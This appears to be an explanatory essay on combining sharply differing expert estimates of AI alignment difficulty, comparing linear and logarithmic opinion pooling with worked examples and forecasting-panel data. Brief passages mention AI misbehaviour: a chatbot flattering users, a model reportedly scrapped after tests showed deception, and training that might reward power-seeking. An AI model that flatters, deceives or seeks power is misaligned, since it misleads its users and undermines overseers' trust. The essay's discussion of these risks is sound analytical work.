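# How to Combine Expert Estimates of AI Alignment Difficulty That Sharply Disagree

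## What do experts say about how hard alignment is, and can their answers be combined?

AI alignment is the branch of research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A chatbot that flatters a user instead of answering correctly is a small example of alignment failing. The larger worry is future systems that would act on their own for long periods and outperform the people in charge of them. The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes the technical task as controlling an AI's motivations well enough to prevent rogue behaviour, even in situations where the AI could go rogue and succeed.

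Alignment difficulty is the amount and kind of work needed to make very capable AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Experts can only estimate it, because the hardest cases involve systems that do not exist yet. Some think the work is nearly finished, and others think it will take decades or fail.

Funders, AI laboratories and governments would still like a single estimate, because their plans depend on it. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) describes how the best plan changes with the difficulty. If alignment is easy, money does more good on other problems, such as criminals or governments misusing AI that works as designed. If it is moderately hard, the money should go to research on supervising AI and to policies that give the leading projects time to use the results. If it is very hard, even decades of intense research may not be enough, and the best use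 of safety testing may be to demonstrate the danger and build support for stopping. A laboratory could cause a catastrophe by relying on methods suited to easy alignment when alignment is hard, while a government that halts AI development when alignment is easy gives up large benefits for little safety.

### The range of views in 2025 and 2026

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who has worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, is near the optimistic end. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), he argued that "intent-alignment is basically happening", though he was not fully convinced. His profile for the research training programme MATS calls the alignment of current models "basically solved" and places the remaining alignment risk in future ones. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he left his safety job in December 2025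 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The same article reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI. His estimate fell from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research.

Other researchers expect a large effort that could well succeed. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable" and that he had never been more optimistic. He also warned that the field still works "on easy mode", since people can read and understand what today's models produce. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) takes a similar view. It argues that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem, and that safety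 will take many imperfect layers of defence and "significant work on safety infrastructure" before and after deployment.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned". But he thinks the evidence so far does little to rule out a very hard problem later, when people can no longer check a model's work directly.

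Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for many years, are at the pessimistic end. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. They write that if researchers build it with anything like present methods or understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Two of the co-authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, dropped the word "expected" in a book later that year, predicting that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*).

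Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is less certain but still very worried. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He says this number is not precise and reflects several basic debates that he expects to stay open until it is too late to change course.

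Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has expressed different views on alignment. In December 2025, according to Transformer, he said that safe and aligned AI was possible but that companies would not deliver it without regulation. By autumn 2026 his outlook was so bleak that The Information drew on it for the headline *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The article followed OpenAI's decision to scrap a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive.

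These statements differ partly because the experts disagree and partly because they are talking about different things. Garriga-Alonso's "basically solved" refers to models that exist now. Dalrymple and Irving give probabilities of extinction. The MIRI researchers predict what will happen if someone builds superintelligence with present methods. Such views can be combined only if they are about the same thing.

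### Scales of difficulty

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, tried to put everyone on a common scale by posting a graph with five levels of difficulty marked along a line. The easiest is "trivial". The second is the steam engine, which engineers made safe through long trial and error while boilers kept exploding. The third is the Apollo programme, a huge organised effort that put people on the Moon. The fourth is P versus NP, a question in theoretical computer science that very able people have worked on for decades without solving. The last is "impossible".

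Olah drew three curves over the line, each showing how one school of thought spreads its belief across the marks. Hubinger uses the graph in the same way, putting some probability on nearly every part of the line. He writes that if the only task is to train away faults that people can easily detect, the world is in the trivial-to-steam-engine range, and he does not expect failure there. He thinks the Apollo range remains very possible and is somewhat sceptical of the P versus NP range.

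The marks are loosely defined. Some readers take "steam engine" to mean that the safety problems of AI will resemble those of boilers, while others take it as an amount of effort. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) uses the second reading and estimates that making steam engines safe took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, far fewer than Apollo took. The work on steam engines was spread over roughly two centuries, and boiler inspectors did most of it between 1855 and 1900.

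*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* offers a finer scale, on which each level corresponds to the method that would be sufficient to align AI powerful enough to transform society. A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), groups the levels into easy, medium and hard.

| Level | Method that would be enough | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody sets clearly bad goals | Easy |
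| 2 | Human feedback: people rate a model's outputs and training favours what they prefer | Easy |
| 3 | Constitutional AI: an AI adds further feedback that simulates human judgment | Easy |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI tools help people supervise work they could not check alone | Medium |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI researchers have helped to improve | Medium |
| 6 | Oversight with advanced interpretability, which means examining a model's internal processes | Medium |
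| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn why misalignment arises | Medium |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because experiments would be useless or unsafe | Hard |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning | Hard |
| 10 | None, because alignment is impossible | Hard |

The scale is ordinal, so level 6 is harder than level 3 but not twice as hard. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* suggests that the steps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are especially large. Averaging experts' levels therefore doesn't work. If one expert says level 2 and another says level 10, the average is level 6, which would mean that advanced interpretability is both necessary and sufficient, and neither expert believes that. One can instead combine the probabilities that each expert gives to each level.

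Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher assigns a 40% probability to levels 1 to 3, 20% to levels 4 and 5, 25% to levels 6 and 7, and 15% to levels 8 to 10. Adding the probabilities from level 1 up to a given level gives the chance that methods up to that level are enough. Methods up to level 5 have a 60% chance of being enough, and methods up to level 7 have an 85% chance. Two experts who both describe alignment as "moderately hard" may assign quite different probabilities to these levels.

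The word "enough" is also ambiguous. On a strict reading, a method is enough only if it keeps working however intelligent AI becomes. On a weaker reading, it only has to work on AI capable of reducing the overall danger, for instance by doing alignment research. Leike has the weaker goal in mind. He says that aligning a superintelligence may be extremely difficult, and that the task for people is to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as they are, which can then take on the harder problem. Two people could agree about every method in the table and still report different levels because one of them used the stricter reading.

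### Four quantities that people confuse

The difficulty of alignment is only loosely related to how many years it will take to solve. Apollo took much more labour than making steam engines safe, yet the Moon landing came eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, because the United States put hundreds of thousands of people to work on it at once. If a problem needs 20,000 person-years and the work divides cleanly, 1,000 researchers would finish in twenty years and 10,000 would finish in two. Real research divides less cleanly, and nobody knows how much of it AI systems will take over.

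The chance of success before a deadline also depends on when the deadline falls. The deadline is usually the arrival of AI too powerful to contain, so an expert who expects it in three years and one who expects it in thirty will disagree about success even if they agree about how much work alignment requires. *How hard a problem is alignment?* therefore treats difficulty and success by the deadline as separate questions. It first estimates the difficulty, then asks whether the field will be done in time and answers "Very likely not", though this assumes the essay's own timelines. The researcher with the invented distribution above would put the chance of success at 60% if the field masters level 5 in time and at 85% if it masters level 7, without changing their estimate of the difficulty.

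The fourth quantity is the chance of an AI catastrophe. Hubinger's estimates show how much these quantities can differ for one person. At the beginning of 2024, he assigned probabilities to three ways in which training might produce catastrophic misalignment. He gave 5–10% to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and has since lowered that to 1–5%. He gave 10–15% to the possibility that later training, which rewards a model for its behaviour, would bring out malicious characters the model had learned to imitate. He gave 20–25% to training on long tasks in the real world, which might reward a model for gathering power. If the 2024 figures are treated as independent, the probability that at least one of these problems is catastrophic is between 32% and 43%. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's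 Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. These estimates are consistent, because for everyone to die within ten years, training must produce a serious flaw, developers must build and use the flawed system in that time, and people must fail to stop it.

### Why estimates of catastrophe are an imperfect proxy

Forecasters have answered questions about catastrophe far more often than questions about difficulty. The gaps are large. In the 2023 study behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, for example, one group put the risk at 20% and the other at 0.12%. It is natural to read such numbers as disguised estimates of alignment difficulty, but a simple breakdown shows the trouble with doing so. The chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI this century is roughly the product of three probabilities:

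- that very capable AI arrives this century;
- that no adequate alignment method is ready when it does;
- that a catastrophe follows, given both.

Two hypothetical forecasters each put the second probability at 50%. One expects very capable AI with 90% probability and thinks a failure of alignment would be disastrous with 80% probability, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36%. The other puts those two probabilities at 30% and 10%, which gives 1.5%. Their totals differ by a factor of 24 even though their views on alignment are identical.

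Real forecasts show the same dependence. The best recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. They answer a survey each month and explain their reasoning in writing. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions.

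The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was about an AI-related global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts answered it for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

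| Median expert's chance of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Changing the assumed speed of progress multiplies the estimated risk by five, for both 2050 and 2100. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that speed matters because faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Their disagreements were also often about society and politics. For example, some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

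Effort also matters. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try" (quoted in Transformer). And some catastrophes would involve no alignment failure. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about smaller disasters, those that kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion, forecasters most often expected them to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, with deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. Attacks that use a well-aligned system would count toward these disasters, so a forecaster can give a high estimate of catastrophe and still believe that alignment is easy.

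The catastrophe figures still give some information about difficulty, since someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible will tend to give a higher number than someone who thinks it is nearly done. But the LEAP medians cannot replace estimates of difficulty, and combining forecasts of catastrophe does not produce a forecast of whether alignment methods will work.

### What a median leaves out

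A median is the middle answer, with half the panel at or above it and half at or below. The median in the table would be 10% if every expert had said 10%. It would also be 10% if 49% of them had said 0.1%, 49% had said 60%, and the other 2% had said 10%. A government might plan very differently in those two cases.

Experts disagreed widely on some of LEAP's questions. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of hard questions in mathematics, by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. Asked how much of the 2040 revenue from newly approved drugs would come from drugs that AI had discovered, a quarter said more than half and another quarter said less than a tenth.

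Experts disagree with each other, and each is also unsure of their own forecast. To measure this individual uncertainty, LEAP asks each expert for 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' distributions and found that 49% of the total variation came from uncertainty within individual forecasters and 51% from disagreement between them.

For example, if one expert expects a value of 10 and another expects 20, each with a standard deviation of 5, the variance within each expert's forecast is 25. Their central forecasts each lie 5 away from the joint average of 15, so the variance between the experts is also 25. The pooled distribution therefore has a variance of 50, half from each source. If both experts moved to 15 without becoming any surer, the variance would fall only to 25. On LEAP's figures, perfect agreement among the experts would likewise remove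 only about half the variance in their pooled forecasts about AI.

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy, and few were statistically significant. The camps in the alignment debate, meaning groups of experts who share most of their assumptions and give similar estimates, are therefore unlikely to be divided by profession.

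### One event, and two ways to write its chance

Experts' probabilities can be combined only if they refer to the same clearly defined event. Dalrymple estimates a 5–8% chance of extinction, assuming that alignment research makes no further progress. Greenblatt has written, according to Transformer, that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments had the will to coordinate and paid for a great deal of safety work. These similar numbers rest on opposite assumptions about safety work, so their average wouldn't estimate the risk under either assumption.

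Question writers therefore have to specify what counts as success, by what date, who will judge it, and how much effort the forecaster should assume. Small differences in wording can decide how a question resolves. In its ninth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released.

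Once the event is fixed, its chance can be expressed as a probability, as odds or as log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 80% means odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, or four to one in favour. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here the natural logarithm. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, so odds of 4 give 4 / (1 + 4) = 80%.

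| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1/49, or about 0.02 | −3.89 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

On the log-odds scale, 50% is zero, and 20% and 80% are equally far from it on either side. The same change in percentage points moves the log-odds more near certainty. Going from 50% to 59% moves the log-odds by 0.36, while going from 90% to 99% moves it by 2.40, because the remaining doubt shrinks from one in ten to one in a hundred.

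The log-odds scale also suits the way evidence changes probabilities. If an observation is three times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, it triples the odds of the claim, whatever they were before. Someone at 50% moves to 75%, and someone at 90% moves to about 96%. In log-odds, both have moved by the same amount, 1.10.

We will use two examples to compare methods of combining expert estimates. The numbers are invented, and they are more sharply divided than the estimates from most real panels.

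**Example A.** Two camps, which deserve equal weight, estimate the probability that an adequate alignment method will exist within ten years. One camp puts it at 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.20. The other puts it at 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49 and log-odds of −3.89. The two estimates are similarly far from 50% in probability, at 40 points above and 48 below, but the pessimistic estimate is much further from even odds on the log-odds scale.

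**Example B.** Two equally weighted camps again disagree, this time about how many years of work are still needed. Each gives a lognormal distribution, so the logarithm of the number of years follows a bell curve. The median is 3 years for the optimistic camp and 48 for the pessimistic camp. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.7 in natural-log years, so one standard deviation roughly doubles or halves the figure. The optimistic camp is 90% sure that the answer lies between about 1 and 9.5 years, while the pessimistic camp's 90% range is about 15 to 152 years, so the two ranges do not overlap.

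Example B also implies that the chance of finishing within ten years is about 96% for the optimistic camp and 1% for the pessimistic one. These figures are close to those in Example A but separate from them. In log-years, the variance is 0.49 within each camp and 1.92 between the camps, so disagreement accounts for about 80% of the total. Across LEAP's questions, disagreement accounted for 51%.

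## Should one average the probabilities or the log-odds?

Once the camps have answered the same question, there are two standard ways to combine their probabilities. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted average of the log-odds and converts the result to a probability. The two methods give almost the same answer when experts roughly agree, but their answers differ by a factor of six when one group says 20% and another says about 0.1%.

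### The two formulas

Each expert gets a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how much trust they deserve, and the weights add up to 1. For two experts with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, the pooled probability p satisfies:

Linear pooling: p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

Logarithmic pooling: ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

In Example A, one camp gives a 90% probability of success and the other gives 2%. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, which gives (90% + 2%) / 2 = 46%. Logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds, 2.20 and −3.89, which gives −0.85, or a probability of 30%.

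Averaging the log-odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The camps' odds are 9 and 1/49, and their product is 9/49. The square root of that product gives combined odds of 3/7, or a probability of 30%.

Unequal weights can widen or narrow the gap between the methods. If the optimistic camp gets three-quarters of the weight, linear pooling gives 68% and logarithmic pooling 66%. If the pessimistic camp gets three-quarters, they give 24% and 9%.

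Both methods extend to questions with more than two outcomes. Linear pooling averages the probabilities of each outcome. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of each outcome, then rescales these means so they add up to 100%. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the computer scientist Eric Neyman uses the example of two weather forecasters. One gives 60% to sun, 36% to cloud and 4% to rain, and the other gives 75%, 5% and 20%. The logarithmic pool is 75%, 15% and 10%, while the linear pool is 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%.

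Neyman also explains what an average of log-odds represents. If experts start from the same probability and then see different evidence, each expert's log-odds are the starting log-odds plus the strength of that evidence. The logarithmic pool is therefore the opinion of an imaginary expert whose evidence had the average strength. If both camps in Example A started at 50%, the optimists have seen evidence of 9 to 1 in favour of success and the pessimists evidence of 49 to 1 against, so the imaginary expert has seen evidence of 7 to 3 against. Whether the evidence should be averaged or added up depends on how much of it the experts share.

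### How far one extreme forecast moves the result

Suppose the pessimistic camp in Example A changes its forecast while the optimistic camp stays at 90%.

| Pessimistic camp's forecast | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 60% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 46% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 45% | 3% |
| 0% | 45% | 0% |

Once the pessimists' estimate is below 2%, lowering it further barely changes the linear pool, which cannot fall below 45% because the optimists' half of the weight always contributes 45 percentage points. The logarithmic pool has no such floor. With equal weights, dividing one camp's odds by 100 divides the pooled odds by 10, however small the odds already are.

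Compared with linear pooling, logarithmic pooling favours whichever group is further from even odds, whether pessimists or optimists. If the pessimists stay at 2% and the optimists move from 90% to 99.99%, the logarithmic pool rises from 30% to 93%, while the linear pool rises only from 46% to 51%. In the first row of the table, the logarithmic pool is higher because 90% is further from even odds than 20%.

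Real forecasts about AI can be just as far apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the concerned group's final median for the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization) was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. With equal weights, averaging these probabilities gives about 10%, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%. A government could treat a 10% risk as an emergency and a 1.7% risk as one serious risk among several.

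Equal weights also have different effects under the two methods. A linear pool would reach 1.7% only if the concerned group had about 8% of the weight, and a logarithmic pool would reach 10% only if that group had about 85%. When forecasts differ by orders of magnitude, choosing a method therefore has much the same effect as choosing which group to trust, even if the weights are equal.

### Splitting and merging outcomes

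Linear pooling gives the same answer whether one merges outcomes before or after pooling, but logarithmic pooling may not. For example, suppose the camps in Example A also predict whether the first adequate method will come from scalable oversight or some other approach, and neither camp changes its total probability of success.

| | Scalable oversight | Another approach | No adequate method | Success in total |
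|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic camp | 80% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Pessimistic camp | 0.2% | 1.8% | 98% | 2% |
| Linear pool | 40% | 6% | 54% | 46% |
| Logarithmic pool | 10% | 11% | 79% | 21% |

The linear pool still gives a 46% chance of success, but the logarithmic pool has fallen from 30% to 21% because the camps disagree about which approach would succeed. If both camps had divided their probability of success among the approaches in the same proportions, the logarithmic pool would have stayed at 30%. Splitting failure into several kinds instead could have raised the pooled chance of success but not lowered it.

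Logarithmic pooling can give a probability outside the range of the experts' forecasts. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2024), a survey of the philosophical literature, describes two forecasters who both give a 50% chance of no rain. One gives a one-sixth chance of heavy rain and a one-third chance of light rain, and the other reverses those figures. Logarithmic pooling over the three outcomes raises the chance of no rain to about 51.5%.

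Linear pooling avoids this problem, and it is essentially the only method that can. Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that, with three or more outcomes, linear pooling is the only method that meets two requirements. First, if all experts give an outcome the same probability, the pooled probability must equal it. Second, the pooled probability of an outcome may depend only on the experts' probabilities for that outcome.

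*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends linear pooling. Its first objection to averaging log-odds uses an example with three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log-odds separately for each event gives each one 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling raises each to one-third, as symmetry requires, but then the pooled probability of the first event rises merely because someone also asked about the other two.

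The objection is correct, but how much it matters in practice depends on how many outcomes the question has. Logarithmic pooling is consistent for a yes-or-no question, so it gives 30% to success and 70% to failure whichever one the question asks about. With more outcomes, whoever writes the question can shift the answer by choosing whether to divide success or failure more finely. Anyone who uses logarithmic pooling should therefore fix the list of outcomes before seeing the forecasts.

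### Evidence that everyone accepts

Logarithmic pooling has its own advantage when new evidence arrives. Suppose a laboratory publishes a result that both camps in Example A consider three times as likely if success is coming as if it is not. Each camp then triples its odds of success, so the optimists' odds rise from 9 to 27, a probability of about 96%, and the pessimists' odds rise from 1/49 to 3/49, a probability of about 6%.

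One can pool the camps' forecasts and then update the pooled forecast on the evidence, or let each camp update first and then pool the results. Both procedures use the same evidence and the same opinions.

| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pooling | 56% | 56% |
| Linear pooling | 72% | 51% |

With logarithmic pooling, the order of pooling and updating makes no difference. Tripling each camp's odds adds 1.10 to its log-odds, so the average also rises by 1.10 and the pooled odds go from 3/7 to 9/7, just as they would if the update came after pooling. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, because from the outside the group behaves like one person who updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

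Linear pooling gives answers 21 points apart depending on whether one pools or updates first. Pooling first gives 46%, or odds of 0.85, and tripling those odds gives 72%. Updating first gives forecasts of 96% and 6%, which average 51%. Elkin and Pettigrew report a 1964 theorem by Albert Madansky showing that such mismatches are normal. For two experts, the two orders agree only if one expert has all the weight, if both thought the evidence equally likely beforehand, or if both give the same forecast after updating.

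The order could also have legal consequences. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine a company that is liable for an injury if its board, taken as a group, was confident enough that its product would cause harm. If the legal threshold were 60% and the board's opinions had the same structure as Example A, the company would be liable under the calculation that gives 72% but not under the one that gives 51%. A court could hardly let its verdict depend on when someone averaged the opinions. Yet both calculations look reasonable, and it is not obvious which one is mistaken, or whether either is.

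A similar difficulty arises when a forecast has several steps. The two hypothetical forecasters from earlier agreed about alignment but put the chance of catastrophe at 36% (90% × 50% × 80%) and 1.5% (30% × 50% × 10%). One can pool their totals, or pool each step and then multiply.

| | Pool the totals | Pool each step, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 19% | 13.5% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 8% | 13% |

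Here both methods give different answers depending on whether one pools the experts' probabilities for each step or their totals. With linear pooling, averaging the conditional probabilities and then multiplying them is not the same as averaging the totals. With logarithmic pooling, the answers differ because a total merges several ways of avoiding catastrophe into one outcome. But the two methods nearly agree when one pools the steps, since the disagreement at each step is moderate and becomes extreme only when the experts multiply their probabilities. Asking the experts for a probability at each step would at least show which step produces the disagreement.

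### When one expert says zero

Under logarithmic pooling, a single expert can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero, because the geometric mean is then also zero, whatever the others believe. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the pooled probability is undefined. Under linear pooling, a zero only lowers the average.

The veto is useful when zeros come from real knowledge, though researchers have usually treated it as a serious defect. Neyman illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and assigns it a probability of 0.04% and each of the others 49.98%. A second expert does the same with the second bed. Together they have nearly proved that the monster is under the third. Logarithmic pooling gives the third bed about 95%, while linear pooling leaves it at 49.98%. If each expert had given 0% to the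 bed they checked, the logarithmic pool would have given the third bed 100%.

Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general defence of the veto. In their basic model, all experts start with the same probabilities, receive only true information and update correctly. A zero therefore means an expert has ruled something out, so everyone else should rule it out too. Experts in this model should ideally treat each other's opinions as evidence and update by Bayes' rule. Baccelli and Stewart show that logarithmic pooling can match this ideal in certain cases, while linear pooling that gives every expert some weight cannot, except in trivial cases.

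Experts on alignment do not fit this model well. They did not start from the same probabilities, and much of their disagreement is about how to interpret evidence that they all have. A pessimist who gives success a probability of zero has not made an observation that rules it out. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed that nobody should assign a probability of zero to any of a finite list of possibilities, which he called Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. The rule prevents a single expert from forcing a logarithmic pool to zero, but an expert who replaces 0% with 0.0001% still has nearly the same influence on the pool.

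### The link to scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The two most common rules are both proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. In its simplest form, a forecast of 46% receives a penalty of 0.54² = 0.29 if the event happens and 0.46² = 0.21 if it does not. The logarithmic rule sets the penalty at minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome.

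Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, prove that each scoring rule has a matching way to pool forecasts. The matching method averages, across experts, the difference between the score an expert would get if the event happened and the score if it did not. Under the quadratic rule, this difference increases linearly with the probability, so the method averages the experts' probabilities (linear pooling). Under the logarithmic rule, the difference is the log-odds, so the method averages the log-odds (logarithmic pooling).

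The match comes with a guarantee. Suppose someone who knows nothing about alignment must make a forecast in Example A and can either toss a coin to choose which camp to copy or submit a pooled forecast. The table shows the average penalty for each option, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Quadratic, if success | Quadratic, if failure | Logarithmic, if success | Logarithmic, if failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
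| Copy a random camp | 0.49 | 0.41 | 2.01 | 1.16 |
| 46% (linear pool) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 30% (logarithmic pool) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of 46% improves on the coin toss by 0.19 whether alignment succeeds or fails. Any other forecast does better than that in one outcome and worse in the other. The logarithmic pool of 30%, for example, does very well if alignment fails but slightly worse than the coin toss if it succeeds. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 30% improves on the coin toss by 0.80 in both outcomes, while 46% guarantees an improvement of only 0.54.

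One way to choose between the methods is therefore to ask how much differences between small probabilities matter. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% receive nearly equal penalties under the quadratic rule (0.98 and 0.998), but quite different ones under the logarithmic rule (4.6 and 6.9). Neyman and Roughgarden describe the choice of scoring rule as a value judgment about such differences, and they argue that the same judgment should guide the choice of pooling method. For catastrophes the difference clearly matters, since a 1% chance of human extinction is ten times worse than a 0.1% chance. But the guarantee only compares a pool with copying a random expert, so finding out which method comes closer to the truth requires a record of past forecasts.

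### Should log-odds be the default?

In 2021, Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, recommended the geometric mean of the odds as the default way to pool forecasts. This is logarithmic pooling with equal weights. He cited its better accuracy in past tests and noted that it gives the same result whether one pools before or after updating. He also argued that linear pooling loses the information in extreme forecasts.

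Sevilla acknowledged that the choice often makes little difference. In his simulations, when individual forecasts lay between about 10% and 90%, the two pools typically differed by no more than 3 percentage points. When forecasts ranged from about 0.7% to 99.2%, the gap could reach 18 points. In his example of four estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war, which ran from 0.39% to 2.21%, linear pooling gives 1.1% and logarithmic pooling about 0.8%. The camps in the alignment debate are much further apart, so the arguments for and against his default matter more there.

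One argument for averaging the log-odds is that extreme forecasts may contain more information. Sevilla imagined an outsider who gives an event a 10% chance and an insider with private information who gives it 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities gives about 5%, and would still give about 5% if the insider had said 0.01%. Averaging the log-odds gives 1.0%, which would fall to 0.3% with the insider's lower forecast. If the insider really knows something, the combined estimate should depend on how sure they are.

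*Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that an extreme probability does not always reflect strong evidence. Suppose two experts forecast the exact sequence of a coin's next 20 tosses. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million, while the other gives one particular sequence 10%. The second expert is claiming to know something remarkable, even though 10% looks more moderate than one in a million.

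The same question arises for the 20% and 0.12% estimates of catastrophe. Someone who starts from even odds will think the sceptical group must have strong evidence, since its odds are more than 800 to 1 against. Someone who starts from 0.1%, because civilisations rarely collapse for good, will think the sceptics have hardly moved from that starting point, while the concerned group has multiplied the odds by about 250. We can't tell from the low number alone which group knows more. Sevilla's argument works for the insider because he specified that the insider had private information, and it would work for the sceptics only if there were separate reasons to think they had such information too.

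There are also situations in which extreme forecasts deserve more influence. A commenter on the essay ran a simulation in which every expert watches the same stream of news but stops at a different, random time. Forecasts tend to become more extreme as news accumulates, so the more extreme experts have usually seen more. Averaging the log-odds beat averaging the probabilities across a wide range of settings. The simulation may fit a question on which some people are better informed, but it is a poor description of a dispute between researchers who have read each other's arguments for years and still disagree.

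One badly wrong expert among many can move a linear pool only a little, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Log-odds have no limits, so a single careless expert can move a logarithmic pool by any amount. *Average probabilities, not log odds* counts this against logarithmic pooling.

Linear pooling has the opposite weakness. Another commenter imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million, and the tenth says one in ten. The linear pool is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. The logarithmic pool is about one in 20 million. A third commenter described a case with the same numbers in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds that it belongs to a very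 common virus. The estimates are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only the estimates will give the same answer in both.

For forecasts of AI catastrophe, the two methods are vulnerable to errors in different places.

| Concerned group | Sceptical group | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 0.01% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
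| 40% | 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 5.1% | 1.1% |

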